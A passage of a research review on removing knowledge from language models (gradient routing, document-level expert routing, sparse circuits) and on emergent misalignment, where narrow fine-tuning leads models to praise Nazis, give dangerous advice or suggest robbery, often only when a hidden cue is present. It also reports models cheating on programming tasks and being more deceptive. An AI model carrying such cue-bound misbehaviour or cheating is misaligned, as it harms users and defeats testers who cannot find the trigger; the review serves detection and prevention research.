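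Leakage stayed below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled, and it fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. With filtering, leakage would be 100%, because the model learns normally from any text that the filter misses.

To check the mechanism, Shilov and colleagues took a model trained with perfect labels and fed it Spanish stories without applying any masks. The stories produced much larger relative gradients in the reserved weights than elsewhere. This shows that updates from related text concentrate in an existing compartment, but not how well a compartment forms when many labels are missing. Spanish is also an easy case because it shares few tokens with English, and Gaber and colleagues found that separate tokens are enough to keep facts apart without any routing.

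### What removing biology costs

Biology is harder to separate because it shares vocabulary with medicine and chemistry. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which makes up 3.7% of the text. They compared masking with two filters, a weak one that drops biology articles and a strict one that also drops articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table gives the compute penalty, which is how much less training an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss.

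| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |

Masking removed the most biology and kept more of the related subjects than the strict filter did. It also reduced general ability somewhat (the paper gives the penalty as 5% in one place and 6% in another), whereas filtering improved it, because the filtered models used the same compute on the remaining subjects. With perfect labels, a developer would probably choose filtering.

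Routing also lets one training run serve several groups of users. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added a small removable module for each restricted subject beside the MLP in every layer. They first tested this on children's stories with four restricted topics. An ordinary model would have needed 95% of its training to match the routed model on topics whose module was switched on, and 96% to match separate models trained on filtered data. They then used modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp in a model with 800 million parameters, and report that models with up to 5 billion parameters stay close to models trained on filtered data.

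Developers can also use gradient routing when they train a finished model further. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this with small sets of weights added to models of up to 32 billion parameters. In several of their tests, deleting those weights also suppressed forms of cheating that their monitor had not flagged.

### Experts that know about commas

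A mixture-of-experts model looks as if it already has compartments. Each layer has many small MLPs, the experts, instead of one large one. A small learned component, the router, gives every expert a probability $p_i$ for the current token and selects the set $K$ of experts with the highest probabilities. From the activations $x$, the layer computes

$$y=\sum_{i\in K}p_i\,E_i(x).$$

The experts in ordinary models often specialise in surface patterns rather than in subjects such as law or medicine. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, grouped tokens by the experts the router tended to select for them, and found groups such as prepositions, definite articles and forms of "to be".

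One reason experts sort tokens by surface type is that the router chooses separately for each token, and nothing rewards it for sending a whole document to the same experts. Training also penalises uneven use of the experts, often measured over only a few documents. If those documents all happen to be medical, an expert on medicine receives too many tokens, while an expert on prepositions receives a similar share in any text. But balancing over a few documents can't be the whole explanation, because the ordinary model in the comparison seems to have balanced its experts over many documents and still sorted tokens by surface type.

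During training, EMO averages the router's probabilities over all the tokens in a document, keeps the experts with the highest averages as the document's pool, and routes every token only to experts in that pool. Suppose a layer has four experts with averages of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the pool has room for two. A comma with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1 would normally go to the third expert. Because the pool contains only the first two, their probabilities are rescaled to 1/3 and 2/3, and the comma goes to the second. The experts in a medical document's pool therefore have to handle its commas as well as its medical terms. The pool size varies randomly between documents so that the model learns to work with subsets of any size.

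The main model has 14 billion parameters, of which it uses about 1 billion for any one token. It has 128 experts per layer, one of them always active, and trained on a trillion tokens. Wang, Bhagia and Min say that it matches an ordinary mixture of experts trained on the same data, but it scores slightly lower on four of the five groups of tests:

| Test | Ordinary experts | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
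| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU (school and university subjects) | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 13.9 | 12.0 |

To extract a smaller model for physics, a developer runs a few physics questions through the full model, keeps the experts with the highest average probabilities in each layer, and discards the rest. On the subject areas of MMLU and MMLU-Pro, EMO lost about 1 percentage point with a quarter of its experts, while the ordinary model lost about 10. With an eighth of the experts, the losses were about 3 and 15 points. The ordinary model's losses are severe, since guessing gives 25% on MMLU and the full model scores only 42%. Its small subsets still performed poorly when the experts were chosen by a more sophisticated method.

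EMO's groups of tokens match subjects such as health, news reporting and US politics, although its developers never gave it subject labels. A language model wrote these descriptions of the groups, but another test used human categories, in this case 24 types of web page. The ordinary model used similar experts for most pairs of types (cosine similarity above 0.6), while EMO's use of experts differed much more between types, especially in later layers.

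### Structure that is easier to read

Liu, Gan and Tegmark proposed brain-inspired modular training in 2023. The brain keeps most of its connections short, and the method gives an artificial network a similar pressure. It places every neuron at a point in space and adds a penalty to the loss,

$$\lambda\sum_{i,j}d_{ij}\,|w_{ij}|,$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two neurons and $w_{ij}$ is the weight that connects them. A weight of 0.5 costs $2\lambda$ over a distance of 4 and $0.5\lambda$ over a distance of 1. Training also swaps neurons' positions when that shortens the connections. In small networks that compute two unrelated formulas, the wiring can separate into two visible clumps. The penalty knows nothing about subjects, though, so a language model with short connections could still mix virology with everything else, just as Golechha and colleagues' reward for separate clusters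 didn't make the clusters specialise.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) removed most of the connections in their models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained the models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 stayed nonzero. Because each neuron has so few connections, the model can't easily spread a concept over many places.

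To measure the effect, they wrote 20 small tasks with two possible next tokens, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they replaced as many components as possible with their average activity while keeping the loss at a set level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

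The quotation-mark circuit has just 12 nodes (single neurons or channels) and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The main components have 41 connections in total, so even for a circuit this small, most of these connections lead outside it.

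Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text, and a later head tests whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute the average, and predicted that the model would then close nested lists wrongly. The model made this error, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence for their account than the circuit's small size, because they derived a new failure from the mechanism and then observed it.

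*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the nonzero weights in these models can be interpreted individually, unlike the weights in dense models.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary (dense) models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to reach the frontier. They suggest using sparse models to study dense ones, and trained a sparse model together with learned translations between its activations and a dense model's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model preferred the other mark. They call these results preliminary.

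### Is the knowledge absent from the rest of the model?

Deleting a reserved region can remove an ability even if the remaining weights still contain most of the knowledge, in a form the model can no longer use. The best comparison is with a model that was never trained on the texts about that subject, and the most informative test is to train both models on the subject and measure how quickly each learns it.

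Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned their Wikipedia models on text that was half biology until the models matched an unfiltered model on biology. The masked model and the strictly filtered one each took 350 steps, and the weakly filtered one took 325. A model that had learned biology normally and then unlearned it by a method that scrambles its internal representations took 50 steps. The masked model needed 92 million tokens of biology, about two thirds of what the original training text contained, which is strong evidence that little usable biology remained.

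However, the model had started with somewhat worse general knowledge, which could also slow relearning. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models that had equally poor general knowledge, it took about as long to relearn the biology as the weakly filtered model, and its loss fell faster at first. They infer that the deletion removed some of the biology only superficially.

The masked model had also learned little biology before deletion. Its compute penalty on the subject was already 85%, so the reserved weights stored the subject poorly. With looser masks and a larger region, the penalty was 30% before deletion and 88% after. A developer who wants a capable version for trusted users therefore has to accept weaker removal. Roland and colleagues face the same choice. In their 800-million-parameter model, half of the batches of restricted text also changed the shared weights.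 Their relearning test used only about half a million tokens per subject, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the knowledge, as would also happen with a filtered model.

Most of these results are measured as loss, and a high average loss can come from a few tokens to which the model gives almost no probability after deletion. Shilov and colleagues reduced this risk by recalibrating the token scores, and found that the loss had risen across biology tokens generally. Their models were too small to test for dangerous abilities, so they could not show that a higher loss means a less dangerous model. They also expect that a user could supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, which deleting knowledge from the weights would not prevent.

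EMO's main experiments show only that the selected experts are sufficient for a subject. The discarded experts may hold copies of the same knowledge, and the attention layers and the permanently active expert serve every subject. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest switching off experts to restrict biomedical knowledge, but testing that would require removing the biomedical experts, keeping all the others, and measuring how quickly the model relearns the subject.

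## Learned behaviour that appears only in some contexts

Developers can choose a boundary in a network, as when they reserve neurons for virology, but fine-tuning can also create unplanned boundaries between contexts where a model shows a learned behaviour and contexts where it doesn't. The GPT-4o model trained on poisonous fish recipes had such a boundary. Researchers study whether learned behaviour stays in its compartment mainly through emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad output makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. The bad behaviour can also seem to disappear while remaining tied to particular cues.

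### From insecure code to bad advice

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without being asked to and without warning the user. The model then sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. This broad misbehaviour largely disappeared when they instead fine-tuned the model on examples where the user requested the same code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security course.

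In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect after training models on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank.

Most studies ask a model a few open-ended questions many times and have another language model grade the answers. Incoherent answers don't count as misaligned, however harmful they sound. The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on which questions are asked. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48. Rates from different studies therefore can't be compared, but rates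 with and without a cue can be compared within the same study.

### Three remedies

Dubiński and colleagues tested three ways of preventing or repairing emergent misalignment. One was to dilute the bad data, as in the recipe experiment. The harmful and harmless recipes were very similar, so the researchers also tried mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations.

Without a cue, the GPT-4o models gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. The researchers then used a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, to request answers in a format resembling the code examples. The rate rose to 25.0% for models trained on 90% insecure code and was still 22.3% for those trained on 20%. The corresponding rates for GPT-4.1 were 43.3% and 31.2%. Diluting the insecure code therefore mostly hid the behaviour rather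 than removing it.

Further training on good behaviour worked much better. Wang and colleagues found that 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated misaligned answers, but they tested this without a cue. Dubiński and colleagues trained their insecure-code models on up to 10,000 helpful conversations. The GPT-4o models then gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding cue, about ten times the rate without it. That is roughly 10 answers out of 2,400, which is much weaker evidence of hidden misbehaviour than the dilution results.

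Inoculation prompting trains a model on examples with an added instruction that requests the bad behaviour or makes it seem acceptable. Developers leave the instruction out when they use the model, hoping it has learned to misbehave only when told to. Betley and colleagues' data with legitimate requests works similarly. GPT-4.1 trained on that data gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but gave them 7.1% of the time when the questions looked like requests for teaching material. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3%.

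The cue that triggers a learned behaviour can be broader than the instruction used in training. In one experiment, the training data contained 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, among 3,000 ordinary examples. Models trained without inoculation gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the format of those 90 examples, while seven of ten models trained with inoculation did so at most 1% of the time. Adding the inoculation instruction to the question brought the rate close to 100%, and some instructions with the opposite meaning also raised it substantially. But when Dubiński and colleagues used a different inoculation instruction, only very similar wording brought the behaviour back. Testers therefore can't easily know in advance which cues to try.

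Training a model on its own answers instead of another model's reduced misaligned answers in some cases. GPT-4.1 was trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions while an inoculation instruction was present. When the instruction was given again at test time, the model gave misaligned answers about 12% of the time after training on its own wrong answers, compared with about 22% after training on another model's. Training on its own answers did not reliably help Qwen3-32B.

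### Separation without good examples

When training data mixes good and bad behaviour, the contrast might teach a model when to behave badly. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) tested whether this contrast is necessary by fine-tuning three models on harmful advice alone. Every training example included the same request for a particular answer format, which served as the cue.

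| Subject | Model | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| Medicine | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 13.0% |
| Medicine | Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% | 12.2% |
| Finance | Qwen 2.5 14B | 16.25% | 40.00% |
| Finance | Llama 3.1 8B | 13.75% | 21.25% |
| Finance | Gemma 3 12B | 6.25% | 32.50% |
| Sports | Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.50% | 25.00% |
| Sports | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.25% | 8.75% |
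| Sports | Gemma 3 12B | 2.50% | 26.25% |

Models trained on the medical data without any cue gave misaligned answers 9.5–23.5% of the time. Putting a cue in every training example was enough to confine most of the misbehaviour to prompts with the cue. Adding good medical examples without the cue made little difference: models gave misaligned answers to 0.2–0.5% of prompts without the cue and 11.8–21.8% of prompts with it.

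The result applies only to the fine-tuning data. All three models had already learned to be helpful assistants, so their earlier training included plenty of good behaviour without the cue. A model that had never learned to be helpful might not separate the two contexts in this way.

Saxena also concludes that the models respond to the cue's meaning rather than its exact wording. Qwen gave misaligned answers 11.2% and 10.0% of the time with two rephrased versions of the format request, compared with 21.8% with the original. But both versions contained the same unusual format markers. A second cue, a sentence about a duck, also worked in several variations, all of which mentioned a duck. These tests show that the wording can vary, but not whether the models respond to the meaning or to the shared words. An unrelated format request would have been a useful comparison.

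The weaker separation in finance may arise because financial ideas are common in general knowledge, as Saxena suggests, but the study doesn't test this. The finance and sports figures may be less precise than they look. All of them are multiples of 1.25%, which suggests 80 answers per condition instead of the 400 described in the method.

### Features that track the misbehaviour

To find out what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues compared its features before and after. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, trained on activations from the middle layer, and proceeded in four steps:

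1. Run the original and the fine-tuned models on 44 test questions, and record the average activity of each latent.
2. Rank the latents by how much their activity rose, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Add each latent's direction to the original model's activations to see whether it causes misaligned answers, and subtract it from the misaligned models' activations to see whether it prevents them.
4. Read the texts that activate the most effective latents most strongly.

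Of the ten latents with the strongest effects, the top one responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others respond to sarcasm or to satirical bad advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to represent morally questionable characters during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens these representations because they make the bad advice more likely. On this account, the misbehaviour spreads because the same characters also behave badly on other subjects.

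The rise in the toxic persona latent separated all the misaligned models in the comparison from the aligned ones. This is weaker evidence than a test on new kinds of models would be, because the researchers had ranked the latents by their rise in nine of the misaligned models. The steering experiments are stronger evidence because they show that the latent's direction affects the answers.

The feature could also give an early warning of misalignment. When Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of correct and incorrect data, the feature became clearly more active with only 5% incorrect data, although the models still gave no misaligned answers to the test questions. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% incorrect data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. This model gave no misaligned answers to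 the main test questions but was more deceptive in other tests.

Wang and colleagues caution that this was a fairly easy case, because they already knew which behaviour to look for and had questions that revealed it. When they ranked latents on the fine-tuning data instead of the test questions, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, but they needed the test questions to check which latents caused the misbehaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) adapts the comparison to cancel out changes due only to the topic of the training data.

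### Looking for a behaviour while its cue is absent

Inspection is most useful if it can reveal a context-bound behaviour without the cue, because testers usually don't know the cue. Wang and colleagues' results at 5% incorrect data are encouraging because the persona feature responded even though the model's answers to the test questions showed no misbehaviour. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on 5% insecure code could still misbehave when given a coding cue, so the persona feature may have been detecting behaviour that the test questions didn't trigger. But a slight general shift, too weak to change any answers, would produce the same result.

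A small independent project in 2026 tried to detect such behaviour directly by comparing a model with hidden misbehaviour to a control intended to be harmless. The researcher had difficulty reproducing the misbehaviour, but found that the control misbehaved more often in one context. The control was a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, fine-tuned on 10,000 supposedly helpful conversations. The software had automatically added Qwen's default system prompt to every conversation. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 5% of the time with that prompt and 2% without it, whereas the original model gave none. As in Saxena's experiment, something present in every training example had become a cue, although here it was unintentional.

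The researcher then used a tool that translates activations into verbal descriptions. Without the cue, the descriptions of the fine-tuned model's activations did not clearly differ from those of the original model's. This is little evidence about whether the tool can find hidden misbehaviour, because the sample contained almost no misaligned answers. In a follow-up with the cue present, the descriptions distinguished misaligned answers from harmless ones fairly well after eight tokens (AUC 0.81–0.84). That could help to catch a bad answer early, but it doesn't show that the tool can detect a behaviour that is not currently active.

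### Forecasting how far a behaviour will spread

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) proposed persona vectors as a way to forecast from training data how fine-tuning will change a model's character. To make a vector for a trait such as evil, researchers run the model with a system prompt that asks for the trait and with one that asks for its opposite, then take the difference between the average activations. Before fine-tuning, they can measure how much further a dataset's answers lie along this direction than the model's own answers. A larger difference predicts that training on the dataset will strengthen the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that these directions form early in pretraining and that vectors from early checkpoints still steer the finished model.

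A single score for a dataset can't show in which contexts the trait will appear. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, therefore tried to predict which questions would be affected. They ran the model on the training prompts before fine-tuning and averaged its activations. For each of 822 new questions, they then calculated

$$d = 1-\cos(h_{\text{question}},\ \bar h_{\text{training}}),$$

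where $h_{\text{question}}$ is the activation on the question and $\bar h_{\text{training}}$ is the average for the training prompts. If the distance $d$ is small, the question resembles the training data in the model's own representation.

The closer a question was to the training data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 without fine-tuning. The −0.73 average overstates how well the method predicts single answers, because Li and colleagues averaged the questions in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer for each combination. In three of the four datasets, open-ended questions, which leave more room for harmful answers, also tended to be closer to the training data. Insecure code, the fourth dataset, didn't show this pattern,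 but distance still predicted harm there.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, forecast how often a behaviour will appear in one subject from how often it appears in another. They trained five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers and fitted

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}})=\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}}),$$

where $p_{\text{trained}}$ and $p_{\text{other}}$ are the rates in the trained subject and in another subject, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. For example, with $\alpha=-0.5$ and $\beta=0.5$, a rate of 50% in the trained subject gives 31% in the other, and a rate of 84% gives 50%.

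For each pair of subjects shown, the line explained at least 90% of the variation across all models and training settings. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted a model they had left out of the fit, the line typically explained 94% of the variation for sycophancy but 67% for unsafe answers. Changing the learning rate or weight decay mostly moved a model along the line, so this limited the spread mainly by weakening what the model learned. Training only the last three layers, however, reduced the slope for unsafe answers. The forecast requires both earlier fine-tuning runs to fit the line and the new model's rate in the trained subject, so it can't replace a score computed from the data alone.

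Nadaf tried to forecast the effects of training from its first step by calculating, for each question, how much that step would favour a prepared misaligned answer over an aligned one. These values correlated at 0.77–0.80 with the changes measured over the next 375 steps. But they mostly identified questions on which any training easily moved the model's preferences. Training on insecure code with a legitimate purpose also moved them, and the first step on ordinary conversations favoured misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on insecure code did.

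### One direction with a switch, or separate mechanisms?

If one internal direction caused all emergent misalignment, a cue could switch that direction on, and a developer could monitor or remove it. But if each dataset created its own mechanism, a monitor built for one would miss the others.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, found evidence that models trained on different kinds of harmful advice share some of the mechanism behind their misalignment. They trained three copies of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model, one each on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, and searched each copy for the attention heads that contributed most to misalignment. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three copies. Replacing the top five heads' outputs with those of the original model reduced misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine,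 from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports. Replacing random heads from the same layers had much less effect. The three shared heads' outputs in one copy could also partly replace those in another.

However, Haseeb and Tahir tested generated answers on only nine questions. They also based all three searches on the same 50 pairs of answers, written by the medical model. This could make the searches agree more than they otherwise would.

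Nadaf found structure shared across subjects in a model before any harmful fine-tuning. A 14-billion-weight Qwen model processed identical answers after a system prompt that described the speaker as reckless and after one that described the speaker as careful. The directions in its activations that distinguished the two cases overlapped strongly across four subjects, including code. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the reckless-versus-careful directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But removing them also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment may show how to block that learning altogether rather than how to stop it spreading.

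Li and colleagues' results are evidence against a single misalignment direction. In the Olmo model they tested, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice were similar (cosine similarity 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised the rate to 15.28%. Haseeb and Tahir's three datasets all consist of advice, so the heads shared across them may reflect that format. Wang and colleagues also found that different datasets activated different combinations of persona features, with insecure code the most distinctive.

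One explanation for these results is that a model already has several partly overlapping directions for kinds of character, and that the subject and format of the training data determine which of them fine-tuning strengthens. This is more likely than one universal direction or a new mechanism for each dataset, neither of which fits the results.

There is less evidence about the switch, because most of these experiments used models that misbehave without a cue. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 500 malicious answers with a cue and 500 harmless answers to the same questions without it. The trained trait appeared strongly with the cue and stayed near its normal level otherwise. Su and colleagues argue that the model learned one character, which the cue activates, and they report that misbehaviour with and without a cue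 involves overlapping representations. A switch would produce this overlap, but the overlap doesn't show that the shared part causes the behaviour in both cases.

A cue might also work without a switch, by making a prompt more like the training data. Li and colleagues' distance results suggest this, but distance hardly predicted the effect of adding a few random tokens to a question, which was the case most like a cue. The added tokens could greatly change how harmful the answers were, yet the correlations between distance and this change were only −0.06 to −0.12. A direction fitted to a fine-tuned model's answers predicted the change better (0.53 to 0.75), but a forecaster would have to train the model before finding that direction.

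Researchers could test whether a cue acts as a switch for misalignment by finding the misalignment direction in a model that misbehaves everywhere and removing it from one that misbehaves only when the cue is present. Both models would need to be trained on the same answers, so that a difference in format couldn't explain the result. If the second model then behaved well even with the cue, the two models would share a mechanism that the cue activates. If it still misbehaved, the cue's effect would probably depend on something else.
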